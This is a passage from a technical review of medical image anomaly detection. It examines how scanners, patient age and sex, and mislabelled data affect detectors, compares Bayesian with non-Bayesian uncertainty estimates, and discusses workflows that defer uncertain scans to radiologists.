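Frotscher and colleagues suspect that the 1.5-tesla scans caused problems because their quality was lower and the training data included few of them. The groups also contained different people, so the scanner may not explain the whole difference. A hospital installing the tool would see only the combined effect of a different scanner and different patients.

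### Age and sex

Another healthy group, 725 people from a study of ageing, was large enough to compare people of different ages. All eight detectors marked more healthy tissue as abnormal in older people, so older patients would get more false alarms. In patients with tumours, age had no significant effect on how accurately seven of the eight detectors outlined the tumour, as measured by the Dice score.

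The training data may be partly responsible. They covered ages 6 to 89, but almost three in five T1 scans came from two projects that recruited children, adolescents and adults up to about 35. Some of the "false" marks in older people may also be real white matter hyperintensities. Frotscher and colleagues counted every mark in this group as false because the participants were healthy volunteers, but healthy older people often have such spots.

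All eight detectors also marked more tissue in men than in women. On T1 scans, FAE's average was 1.05% for men and 0.60% for women, and Disyre's was 0.14% and 0.10%. Men's brains are larger on average, and the researchers aligned the scans without rescaling them. This could explain part of the difference, but the study did not test it.

Frotscher and colleagues suggest thresholds that depend on the scanner or the patient's demographic group. Conformal p-values calculated within each group would give each its own threshold, if the hospital has enough normal scans from each group.

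Age can also make a detector look better than it is. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning* (2022) describes a benchmark that combines scans of healthy people from routine care with scans of tumour patients from a public collection. The healthy people were 45 years old on average and the patients 60. If both age distributions follow a bell curve, ranking everyone by age would give an AUC of about 0.76 without any information about tumours. Because the healthy scans came from one source and the abnormal ones from another, a detector could also score higher by picking up differences between the scanners. A detector with a high AUC on such data may do worse in a hospital where healthy and ill patients have similar ages and use the same machine.

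### Unfamiliar scanners and more training data

Frotscher and colleagues compared stroke patients scanned on scanners in the training data with stroke patients scanned on other scanners, to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the lesion. On the other scanners, ANDi's Dice score fell from 0.28 to 0.21 and Disyre's from 0.43 to 0.38. When they compared patients with similar amounts of damaged tissue, scores fell most clearly for the largest strokes. The scanner made less difference for small strokes because they were hard to find on any scanner.

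PatchCore had the same Dice score, 0.15, on familiar and unfamiliar scanners, but its false marks in healthy people varied more between groups than any other detector's. A maker could therefore report that PatchCore's accuracy did not drop on new scanners, while a hospital with a 1.5-tesla machine saw many false marks on healthy brains. Testing only on patients with lesions would not reveal this problem.

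More training data of the same kind may not help much. Frotscher and colleagues retrained the detectors on only 92 T1 scans, 3% of the full set. Apart from UniAD, they had almost the same Dice scores as before, and apart from UniAD and IterMask, they marked a similar share of healthy tissue. (RIAD was not part of this experiment because its training was unstable, and PatchCore's stored collection came from only 92 scans in the main experiment too.)

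From this, Frotscher and colleagues conclude that the detectors' design limits them more than the amount of data does. The experiment supports this for familiar scanners. It doesn't show whether training on scans from more hospitals would help a threshold hold in new ones, because the full training set came from only six scanners and the test of false marks used the group scanned under familiar conditions.

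If 30 times as many scans barely change the errors, most of those errors do not come from a shortage of similar scans, so a Bayesian detector's estimate of epistemic uncertainty could miss them. This evidence is indirect, because two versions of a detector can have the same average accuracy but disagree about individual patients.

### When is a flag wrong?

All these false-positive rates depend on knowing which marks are wrong. At a single hospital in Utrecht, van Hespen, Zwanenburg and colleagues (2021) had a neuroradiologist check what their detector had flagged (*An anomaly detection approach to identify chronic brain infarcts on MRI*). They had trained it on patients without infarcts, which are areas of tissue that have died from lack of blood, and tested it on 225 patients with 553 infarcts that an expert had already outlined.

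The detector compresses each small patch of the scan into a code of 100 numbers, rebuilds the patch, and compresses the result again. It then scores the patch by how much the two codes differ, relative to the differences in the training patches. The researchers used a fixed threshold, flagging scores above 3, and ignored isolated patches. In the 45 patients they used to choose the design, the detector found 68% of the infarcts and gave six flags per patient. In the 225 test patients, it also found 68% but gave about nine flags per patient. The number of flags per patient rose by almost half even though both groups were random samples of one hospital's patients, scanned with the same scanner and settings.

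The detector produced 1,953 flags in total. How many were correct depends on what the hospital wants it to find:

| What counts as a correct flag | Correct flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| An infarct that the expert had outlined | 374 | 19% |
| Any infarct, including newly discovered ones | 400 | 20% |
| Any infarct or white matter hyperintensity | 1,265 | 65% |
| Anything except normal tissue | 1,390 | 71% |

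The last row includes 115 image artefacts, for example from patients who moved. Flagging an artefact is a false alarm to a doctor looking for infarcts, but it could help the technician decide whether to repeat the scan.

The second row includes 26 infarcts that the expert had missed, many of them in the cerebellum or the uppermost slices, where readers may look less carefully. A standard benchmark would have counted all 26 as errors. But one neuroradiologist judged them after the detector had marked them, so automation bias may have influenced the judgments. A second reader who didn't know which spots the detector had marked would have given stronger evidence.

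The neuroradiologist also reviewed only the flagged tissue and did not search the rest of the brain again, so the figures leave out any infarct that both the expert and the detector missed. The true sensitivity may therefore be lower than 68%. The infarcts that the detector is known to have missed were nearly all smaller than 1 mL and together made up only 2.5% of the total infarct volume.

Van Hespen and colleagues consider pointing a radiologist to a few healthy spots less of a problem than missing disease. This is reasonable for one patient, but the detector gave 75 flags for every new infarct it found. Whether checking them is worth a radiologist's time depends on how much the new infarcts matter for treatment, which the study did not examine.

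### A flag on a scan labelled normal

Brain scans of newborns are even harder to label, because the brain is still developing and varies widely. In *Unsupervised abnormality detection in neonatal MRI brain scans using deep learning*, Raad, Chinnam and colleagues (2023) trained several autoencoders on 80 scans that radiologists had scored as normal. In one of these scans, several of the models marked an area in the right occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. The team's neuroradiologist looked again and confirmed an anomaly.

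If this scan had been in a healthy test group, the mark would have counted as a false positive. But this is a single case, and the same models often marked harmless variation in the fluid around the brain.

The study's accuracy figures are weak evidence. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, but there were only eight abnormal scans, so a 95% interval would run from about 0.65 to 1. Raad and colleagues also left out every scan with an intermediate score, which made the task easier than it would be in a clinic. They also tried the models on scans from outside the project, but decided the results were "not suitable for inclusion". The published figures therefore cover only the data on which the method worked. If other teams do the same, the literature will make thresholds appear to transfer better than they do.

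Wrong labels can also raise the threshold. Suppose a hospital sets a conformal cutoff of 0.05 with 199 held-out "normal" scans, but five of them contain missed lesions and have the five highest scores. A new scan is flagged only if at most nine held-out scans score at least as high, and the mislabeled scans account for five of those nine. The false-flag rate among truly normal scans falls from 5% to about 2.6%, but the higher threshold also makes the tool miss more lesions.

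Researchers disagree about whether hidden disease in the training data matters much. Van Hespen's team expects little effect, because normal patches vastly outnumber abnormal ones. The review of 33 studies cites an experiment by Behrendt and colleagues in which including 3% abnormal cases in the training data significantly reduced the AUC for tumours. Both could be right, since a large tumour fills many more patches than a small infarct.

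### No uncertainty to check

These benchmarks show that scores shift between scanners, age groups and sexes. They cannot show whether uncertainty estimates would have warned anyone, because the detectors didn't output any. Frotscher and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as outside the scope of their study and call for future evaluations to report them.

The review also does not give the number of its 33 studies that reported calibration or uncertainty. Its reviewers recorded each study's model, data, threshold and accuracy, but had no category for calibration or uncertainty. Its results tables contain only Dice scores, AUCs and areas under the precision–recall curve.

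When a study reports an uncertainty interval, the interval usually describes the whole group of patients. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* gives 95% confidence intervals for the AUC of a detector intended for radiotherapy, but none for individual patients. The researchers also scored each patient on the slice with the largest annotated abnormality, a slice that a hospital could not identify in advance.

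In Frotscher and colleagues' data, PatchCore wrongly marked an average of 0.17% of the brain among the men in the ageing study, with a standard deviation of 0.61%. The standard deviation is almost four times the average, which means that a small number of scans had most of the false marks. If a detector also reported its uncertainty, a more useful test would be whether that uncertainty was higher for those scans than for the rest.

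## Controlled comparisons of Bayesian and non-Bayesian detectors

Unlike those benchmarks, a few experiments measure uncertainty, comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods on the same data. Some test whether a method's uncertainty identifies its wrong verdicts. Others test whether it identifies inputs unlike the training data, and a method can do well on one test but fail the other.

### Rejecting uncertain verdicts

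Yong and Brintrup made the most direct comparison. They trained plain, variational and Bayesian autoencoders on normal examples from eight public data tables and two sets of factory measurements, from a hydraulic system and a forge. They then used each model to classify a test set and withheld its most uncertain classifications. They measured accuracy as the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, so a detector with 90% sensitivity and 40% specificity scores 60%. They calculated the gain from withholding classifications as the average improvement in this score over many rejection rates, with more weight on the low ones.

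| Data | Plain autoencoder, before rejection | Gain | Bayesian ensemble, before rejection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tables | 80.3% | 4.3 points | 83.4% | 4.6 points |
| Hydraulic system | 85.2% | 2.9 points | 93.5% | 3.2 points |
| Forge | 77.6% | 6.3 points | 78.2% | 6.5 points |

The ensemble of ten autoencoders gained only 0.2 to 0.3 points more from rejection than the single autoencoder. Its main advantage came from averaging ten networks, which made it more accurate even before rejection, by as much as 8.3 points on the hydraulic data. Since the prior had almost no influence in this experiment, an ordinary ensemble with no Bayesian justification would probably have done about as well.

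The gains from rejection may understate the quality of the ensemble's uncertainty, because an accurate detector has fewer errors left to reject. On the hydraulic data, rejection recovered about half of the ensemble's 6.5-point shortfall from a perfect score, compared with a fifth of the plain autoencoder's 14.8-point shortfall. Variational inference also gained 6.3 points on the public tables, more than either the ensemble or the plain autoencoder. But dropout was less accurate than the plain autoencoder on the hydraulic data even after rejection (85.8% against 88.1%). When Yong and Brintrup measured accuracy by AUC, the ensemble gained slightly less than the plain autoencoder on both sets of factory data.

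ExCeeD, the non-Bayesian stability method, had an average gain of zero on the public tables, 0.1 points on the hydraulic data and 4.4 points on the forge data. The test was unfair to ExCeeD because Yong and Brintrup set the contamination factor to zero. At that setting, ExCeeD's estimated chance of a flag for an example that scores higher than 99% of the training set is 0.6 with the forge's 51 training parts and practically zero with 4,000. A large training set therefore makes nearly every decision look certain.

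How reconstruction errors were converted to anomaly probabilities mattered more than the Bayesian step. On the public tables, rejection improved accuracy in only 18% of runs with plain ranks, but in 83% with the rescaling that sets every below-average error to zero. On the hydraulic data, the share rose from 41.5% to 94.5%. These figures combine the plain and Bayesian models. Fitting an exponential curve to the errors, combined with the rescaling, worked well on the public tables and hydraulic data, but on the forge data it helped in only 44% of runs.

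For their main results, Yong and Brintrup used whichever curve gave the best accuracy on the test data. A hospital would need labelled abnormal scans to make that choice, so it should expect smaller gains. On most tasks, the models reached 90% accuracy only after withholding 40% of their verdicts, which would leave radiologists with many scans to read unaided. The experiment included no scans and did not measure calibration.

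### Sixty slices of brain MRI

*Bayesian Autoencoder for Medical Anomaly Detection* (Roy, 2025) reports a larger advantage on scans. The detector was a variational autoencoder trained to reconstruct MRI slices from a public collection of brain tumour patients. Its AUC for distinguishing slices with a tumour from those without was 0.834, compared with 0.751 for a deterministic autoencoder.

The test set had only 30 slices of each kind, although the collection contained more than 24,000 slices with a tumour. With so few slices, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.05 and a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.94. The deterministic autoencoder's interval is 0.63 to 0.87. Both models scored the same slices, and the same ones were probably difficult for both, so the difference between their AUCs is more precise than these intervals suggest. But even if the AUCs had a correlation of 0.5, the difference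 of 0.083 would have a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could explain it.

The "normal" slices came from the tumour patients, so they may not show healthy anatomy. Slices without a tumour are also more likely to come from the top or bottom of the head, where there is less brain to rebuild. Roy's score averages the error over the whole image, so these slices could score lower for that reason alone.

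The model is Bayesian only in a limited sense, because it draws five codes for each slice but keeps the network's weights fixed. Roy calls the spread between the five reconstructions epistemic uncertainty. Used alone as an anomaly score, this spread had an AUC of 0.644, with a 95% interval that extends almost to 0.5. The aleatoric part alone had an AUC of 0.846, slightly higher than that of the full score.

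The full score may lose information because part of it divides each pixel's squared error by the uncertainty. If a tumour makes the squared error four times as large and the uncertainty twice as large, the result only doubles. Some of the improvement is also unrelated to uncertainty. Removing the attention layers, which help the network relate distant parts of an image, lowered the AUC by 0.039. Removing the aleatoric part lowered it by 0.033, and removing the epistemic part lowered it by 0.044. If the deterministic autoencoder had no attention layers, these layers could account for almost half of the gap. Roy did not test calibration.

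### Foreign chest X-rays

The gap was clearer in an experiment by Cosarinsky, Gaggion and colleagues (2026) in *CheXmask-U*. Their network outlines the lungs and heart on a chest X-ray with linked landmarks. They drew 50 codes for each image and used the spread of the resulting landmarks as the uncertainty. The task was to find foreign images, such as X-rays of other body parts, in a large public collection. The landmark spread separated them with an AUC of 0.98 in one version of the network and 0.93 in another, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for an isolation forest.

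However, the isolation forest's only input was the width of the network's distribution over codes, so both methods relied on the same network's uncertainty. The result favours measuring that uncertainty at the landmarks, but it doesn't show how an isolation forest would perform with ordinary image features.

The definition of a foreign image also favoured the landmark spread. Cosarinsky and colleagues counted an image as foreign if the automatically estimated Dice score of its outlines, a measure of their quality, was below 0.7. The landmark spread tends to be large when outlines are poor, so the test partly compared two measures of outline quality.

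The experiment also does not compare a full Bayesian method with a non-Bayesian one, because the network's weights were again fixed. In a separate test, the team tried dropout, which varies the network, on 255 images that two experts had annotated. With 50 samples, uncertainty correlated with the actual landmark error at about 0.6 for both dropout and the sampled codes. Dropout took 142 seconds, compared with 9 for the sampled codes.

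In the version with the AUC of 0.98, landmark uncertainty rose as the researchers added noise to the images, but fell again when the noise became very heavy. A badly corrupted X-ray could therefore look more reliable than a moderately noisy one.

### Patients missing from the training data

Patient records allow a cleaner test of unfamiliarity, because researchers can remove a known group from the training data and check whether uncertainty is higher for that group. *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020) reports such a test on 21,139 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. The models predicted which patients would die in hospital, and the uncertainty came from ensembles or dropout. For comparison, the researchers trained a variational autoencoder and used its reconstruction error to detect novelty.

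The ensembles were better at identifying doubtful predictions. When the researchers left out the patients with the most uncertain predictions, the ensembles ranked the remaining patients' risks more accurately. This worked only after the researchers gave deaths extra weight in training, because just 13% of the patients died. Leaving out the patients with the highest reconstruction error made the ranking slightly worse, probably because some extremely ill patients have unusual records but are easy to classify.

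The autoencoder was better at identifying unfamiliar patients than the ensembles and dropout. Its detection AUC was above 0.5 for every group the researchers had removed, while theirs stayed close to 0.5 for most groups. The ensembles and dropout assigned even less uncertainty to planned admissions than to familiar patients. But the autoencoder had no clear advantage for patients with an illness missing from the training data, which is the case closest to a novelty detector's intended use.

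The detectors differed most on corrupted data. When Meijerink and colleagues multiplied one measurement by 10 or 1,000, the autoencoder's error rose, but the ensembles became more certain. To see why, suppose five models predict death from body temperature alone. All give even odds at 38°C, and each further degree raises the log-odds by between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on the model. At 40°C, their estimates range from 83% to 92%. If a faulty sensor reports 100°C, all five give a risk of practically 100%, so they agree even though no patient could have that temperature.

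The ensembles' low uncertainty for planned admissions is defensible, because their predictions were accurate even though the training data contained no such patients. Their predictions for emergency admissions were less accurate, and their uncertainty was higher. A doctor who only wants to know whether to trust a risk estimate doesn't need a warning about every unfamiliar patient. But this defence doesn't apply to a tool whose purpose is to flag unfamiliar scans.

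*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020), a follow-up from the same company, also cast doubt on the defence. It tested more methods and added 38,072 stays from other American hospitals. In the Boston data, uncertainty was this time barely better than guessing at identifying emergency admissions. The models still predicted poorly for these patients, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most models on familiar patients. The two studies used the same hospital's records but different models and features, so the ensembles' apparent ability to flag patients they predict poorly for seems to depend on those choices.

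The two novelty detectors, an autoencoder and a simpler statistical model, also failed to detect most of the removed groups, though they did less badly than the other methods. The exception was newborns, whose records differed most from the rest. The detectors were most useful when the researchers treated all the patients from one database as foreign to a model trained on the other. This task was easier because the records from the two databases hardly overlapped.

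Two Bayesian methods also performed well on corrupted data. One was an ensemble whose training pulls each member towards a different random starting point. The other used variational inference, but it predicted deaths with an AUC of only about 0.63 in the Boston data. Ulmer and colleagues suspect its outputs varied because it fitted the data poorly.

### Distance from the training data

A possible explanation comes from Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*. They used records of 7,664 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it within 13 years. They compared variational inference, an ensemble of 500 networks and SNGP, a "distance-aware" model that puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network. The network is constrained so that patients with different records stay apart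 in its internal representation. As with the brain growth charts, SNGP's uncertainty rises with distance from the training data.

The three methods had almost identical AUCs, between 0.857 and 0.863, and each had an average calibration error of 1.1 percentage points. SNGP's epistemic uncertainty was higher where its predictions were worse, but the other two methods' predictions became more accurate as their epistemic uncertainty rose.

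The cause seems to be the way classifiers learn. If a patient's predicted risk p is already close to 0 or 1, changing the log-odds hardly affects the training loss, so different networks can settle on very different values. Under a simple approximation, the variance of the log-odds is proportional to

1 / [p(1 − p)]

This is 4 at a risk of 50% and 51 at a risk of 2%, so a patient with an obviously low risk can appear about 13 times as uncertain as a borderline one, however many similar patients the training data contain. In simulated data, where the researchers controlled the noise and the number of examples in each region, the uncertainty of the ensemble and the variational model mostly rose with the noise, while SNGP's rose where examples were scarce.

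*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* had also compared ensembles with SNGP, and Blattmann and colleagues cite their group's earlier work as showing that SNGP detects unfamiliar inputs better. An autoencoder's error and a one-class SVM's score also roughly measure distance from the training data. Whether a method measures this distance may matter more than whether it is Bayesian. The prostate study suggests this explanation but did not test it, because it included no novelty detector.

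### Two image experiments with opposite winners

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a large test on medical images, fits the explanation. It applied 24 detection methods to classifiers for brain MRI, surgical video and tissue slides. The foreign images that were hardest to detect were related to the training images. For a brain classifier trained on healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, these included MRI scans showing strokes or tumours. The table gives the AUC for detecting such images.

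| Method | What it uses | Brain MRI | Surgical video | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | The classifier's confidence | 0.535 | 0.502 | 0.559 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Confidence averaged over random versions of the network | 0.532 | 0.501 | 0.558 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the training images in the network's features | 0.962 | 0.765 | 0.632 |
| ViM | Features and outputs combined | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.627 |

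Adding dropout, the only approximately Bayesian method of the 24, barely changed how well the classifier's confidence detected novel inputs, and performance was close to guessing with or without it. Confidence failed in the surgical classifier because it could be higher on unfamiliar video than on familiar video. When the classifier identified an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% in familiar video and 94% in unfamiliar video of robotic instruments.

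The distance methods' high scores on brain MRI may partly reflect differences between scanners, because the strokes and tumours came from other collections. Gutbrod and colleagues found evidence of a similar effect for their best method, which was much less accurate when foreign tissue slides came from the same scanner and institution as the training slides. They also tuned the methods on examples of the foreign images, which a hospital would not have in advance.

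Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, got the opposite result on chest X-rays. They trained a Bayesian network to distinguish pneumonia, COVID-19 and normal images, with an added penalty for confident errors and uncertain correct predictions. They tested it on 8,500 X-rays with other findings, such as a collapsed lung. Using the network's uncertainty to detect these X-rays gave an AUC of 0.711, or 0.745 after a further calibration step. Six methods based on the same network's features, including Mahalanobis distance, gave AUCs of 0.59 to 0.65.

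The choice of foreign images may explain the reversal. Xu and colleagues took them from the same public collection as their normal training images, so a feature-based method could not rely on differences between collections. The penalty may also have helped, since it trained the uncertainty directly and the other methods had no comparable training. The test set is too large for chance in image selection to explain the gap, but the researchers trained with only one random seed.

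Even the best AUC would be of limited clinical use. If the scores of familiar and foreign images followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flagged 5% of the familiar images would catch only about 24% of the foreign ones. The calibration result is ambiguous. The added step improved the alignment it was designed to improve, but the usual calibration error on familiar images rose from 0.56% to 1.00%. The researchers did not measure calibration on the foreign images.

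Other recent work does not compare Bayesian with non-Bayesian detectors. For example, *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compares a detector inspired by isolation forests only with other non-Bayesian methods.

### Rankings without calibrated probabilities

| Study | Data and task | Better result | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and Brintrup | Tables and factory data; reject doubtful verdicts | Bayesian ensemble, mainly because it was a better detector | Accuracy after rejection |
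| Roy | Brain MRI; find tumour slices | Variational autoencoder, but chance could explain it | Ranking |
| Cosarinsky and colleagues | Chest X-rays; find foreign images | Spread of sampled landmarks | Ranking |
| Meijerink and colleagues | Intensive care records; find doubtful predictions and unfamiliar patients | Ensembles for doubtful predictions, novelty detector for most unfamiliar patients | Ranking, and calibration of death risks |
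| Ulmer and colleagues | Intensive care records; find unfamiliar patients | No reliable winner; novelty detectors best on a different database | Ranking |
| Blattmann and colleagues | Prostate cancer records; find doubtful predictions | Distance-aware Bayesian model, with no novelty detector tested | Ranking, and calibration of death risks |
| Gutbrod and colleagues | Three types of medical image; find foreign images | Non-Bayesian methods that use features | Ranking |
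| Xu and colleagues | Chest X-rays; find foreign images | Calibrated Bayesian uncertainty | Ranking, and calibration on familiar images |

None of these studies compares calibrated probabilities from a Bayesian and a non-Bayesian detector on the same scans after a known shift. Researchers measured calibration only for classifiers' predictions of death or disease. A radiologist therefore can't use these studies to judge which kind of detector's "20% chance that this scan is abnormal" is more trustworthy on a new scanner.

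Researchers could find out by scanning the same people on two machines, so that little changes except the scanner. Both detectors would use the same type of network and train on the same healthy scans from the first machine. The researchers would convert both detectors' scores into probabilities using the same labelled scans, also from the first machine. They would then check whether about 20% of the scans from the second machine that were given a 20% probability of being abnormal were in fact abnormal. Measuring this to within five percentage points takes about 250 scans at that probability alone, far more than Roy's 60 slices. The researchers would also need to test an ordinary ensemble with as many networks as the Bayesian detector. Otherwise, as in Yong and Brintrup's experiment, much of the apparent benefit of the Bayesian uncertainty could come from averaging several networks.

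## Workflow studies: sending uncertain scans to a radiologist

A hospital can use a tool's uncertainty to route scans without showing it to anyone. The tool decides the clear cases, and a radiologist reads the rest. Researchers have mostly tested this by simulation, using old scans for which they know the radiologists' decisions and the patients' eventual diagnoses. Almost all of these studies use supervised classifiers rather than novelty detectors.

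### Two cutoffs and three outcomes

The tool passes a scan as normal if its score is below the lower cutoff, flags it if the score is above the upper cutoff, and defers anything in between to a radiologist. Finck and colleagues' "inconclusive" band for head CTs had the same structure. Moving the cutoffs farther apart defers more scans and leaves fewer errors among those the tool classifies itself.

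The best cutoffs depend on what each outcome costs. If p is the probability that a scan is abnormal, and radiologists are always right, the cheapest rule is to

pass the scan if p < (cost of a read) / (cost of a miss)

flag it if p > 1 − (cost of a read) / (cost of a false alarm)

and defer it otherwise. Suppose a read costs 1 unit, a false alarm 10 and a miss 200. The cutoffs are then 0.5% and 90%. Here are 1,000 scans, sorted by the tool's score:

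| Score band | Scans | Abnormal | Chance that a scan is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Low | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Middle | 130 | 7 | 5% |
| High | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Highest | 20 | 19 | 95% |

The hospital could divide the work in several ways:

| Scheme | Scans read by a radiologist | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
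| Tool passes the lowest band and flags the highest | 480 | 1 | 1 | 690 |
| Tool also passes the low band | 180 | 4 | 1 | 990 |
| Tool passes the lower three bands and flags the upper two | 0 | 11 | 31 | 2,510 |

The tool gets 0.4% of scans wrong when it decides 520 of them, and 4.2% wrong when it decides all 1,000. The result depends on the cost of a miss, because above 500 units even scans in the lowest uncertainty band would be worth sending to a radiologist.

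Real radiologists also make mistakes. If they miss 10% of abnormal scans, having them read every scan results in five misses. Letting the tool decide the lowest and highest bands reduces this to about four, because the tool flags the two scans in the highest band that a radiologist would have missed. A deferral scheme can therefore improve accuracy as well as save work.

*Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* uses a similar calculation to set its cutoffs, with penalties of 2 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.15 for an abstention. By the formula above, a tool using these penalties could dismiss an image with up to a 7.5% chance of showing a tumour, which seems high for cancer.

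To fill in the first table, a novelty detector's developer would need labelled abnormal scans.

### Screening mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the use of two cutoffs on mammograms from the German screening programme. They developed the AI and set the cutoffs with exams from six screening sites, then tested the scheme on 82,851 exams from two other sites. Of these exams, 2,793 showed cancer. They weighted the results to match the mix of cases in real screening.

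| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams the AI correctly passed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, with the most exams passed | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, at the main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, with the fewest exams passed | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but at the main setting the combination was better than either. The exams on which the AI was weakest went to the radiologist, and the AI's AUC on the rest was 0.982. The cutoffs worked about as well at the new sites, where the AI passed 63.0% of exams, as at the original six, where it passed 60.7% of test exams.

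Leibig and colleagues used one radiologist for comparison, while the German programme uses two. They also counted only cancers that screening had found, so the study can't show whether the AI would have caught cancers that both radiologists missed. The company Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

A radiologist won't necessarily do better than the tool on scans that it scores in the middle of the scale. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, a second model that learns when to defer to a clinician. Training it requires the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each past case.

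Take a score z at which the AI reports no disease, and let λ be the weight given to sensitivity, with 1 − λ for specificity. Deferring helps if the clinician finds a disease that is there, and does harm if the clinician suspects one that isn't. It is therefore worthwhile if

λ × P(z and clinician positive | disease) > (1 − λ) × P(z and clinician positive | no disease)

A corresponding rule applies to scores at which the AI reports disease. Few past cases share any one score, so CoDoC smooths its probability estimates across neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, many cutoffs fit a small dataset equally well, and some fail on new patients.

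Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. Compared with the usual two readers and arbitration, it reduced false positives by 25% and clinical workload by 66%, with equivalent cancer detection. (Based on the specificities they report, 96.1% and 96.9%, the reduction in false positives appears closer to 20%.) They also tested it with five commercial tools for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It reduced false positives for three of the tools, but the researchers showed that no deferral strategy based on the score could have achieved a significant improvement for the other two. A hospital therefore can't assume that deferral will help with the tool it already has.

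A later system for staging liver scarring used the same idea and reduced the need for radiologist assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*.

### Reading by AI only when it is certain

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands simulated a workflow in which each mammogram was given a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty. If the uncertainty was low, the probability alone determined whether the woman would be recalled for further tests. If it was high, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The simulation, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), used 41,469 exams from 15,522 women in Utrecht. The researchers set the thresholds using exams from half of the women and tested them on exams from the other half.

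The AI read 38% of the exams alone. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 for two radiologists, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on exams it was certain about and 0.87 on exams it was uncertain about, so the uncertainty separated easier exams from harder ones. But the test half contained fewer than 200 cancers, too few to rule out a small loss in detection.

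Under the scheme, the AI would have missed one cancer that screening had found, in the 52-year-old woman described earlier. The first radiologist had also rated her mammogram as normal, and she was recalled only because the second radiologist disagreed.

The AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. A human check of these recalls would add little work, since there are only about 4.5 per 1,000 exams. Checking the exams that the AI passed as normal would cancel most of the savings in work.

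The uncertainty measure that worked best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest when the predicted probability of cancer is 50% and falls equally on both sides, so an entropy limit amounts to two cutoffs on the probability. Like the total uncertainty in Yong and Brintrup's method, entropy does not show whether several models disagree. It also treats a 10% and a 90% chance of cancer as equally certain, although wrongly dismissing a woman with cancer is much worse than wrongly recalling a healthy one. A separate threshold for recall only partly corrects this.

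Hong (*DEGRE*, 2026) kept disagreement separate from average confidence by training a small network on both an ensemble's average confidence and its variance. Across twelve medical imaging benchmarks, this reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble. The curve plots the error rate among the cases a tool keeps against the share it keeps, so a smaller area is better. The result suggests that disagreement could improve deferral, but it comes from benchmarks, not a reading workflow.

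A single cutoff on the AI score can save more work than the Dutch scheme. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a simulation on 30,724 Norwegian exams in which radiologists would read only those with a high AI score. This cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The two studies used different populations, imaging methods and AI models, so they don't show which rule is better.

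### Chest X-rays, one finding at a time

A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, and a tool's uncertainty can differ between them. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, reported on a model that can abstain separately on each of four findings: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs and consolidation. When the model withheld 30% of its calls on a large American dataset, its balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate) fell by 25–36%, and its balanced accuracy rose by 0.07 to 0.09.

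Together, these figures imply that the balanced error among the remaining calls was still between 12% and 27%, which is too high for a tool to work without a radiologist.

The study appeared in *Scientific Reports*. An earlier preprint, *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025), had more mixed results. On the same American dataset, the model withheld 43% of its predictions on consolidation, but its AUC on the rest fell from 73.3% to 68.0%. The preprint also used a rule that accepted an image if the model was confident about any one finding. An uncertain prediction about the lungs could therefore be accepted because the model was confident that the heart was normal.

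The team later tested abstention on 11,212 American X-rays and two other datasets. ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), its repository for a revised manuscript, gives gains of 0.04 to 0.09 in balanced accuracy, a wider range than Yesil reports. The other two datasets also showed a benefit.

The entropy cutoffs were quite permissive. For an enlarged heart, the preprint used a cutoff of 0.58 on two datasets, which withholds predictions with a probability between about 27% and 73%. A probability of 25% therefore counts as a confident "no", even though one in four patients given that probability would have an enlarged heart if the probabilities were calibrated.

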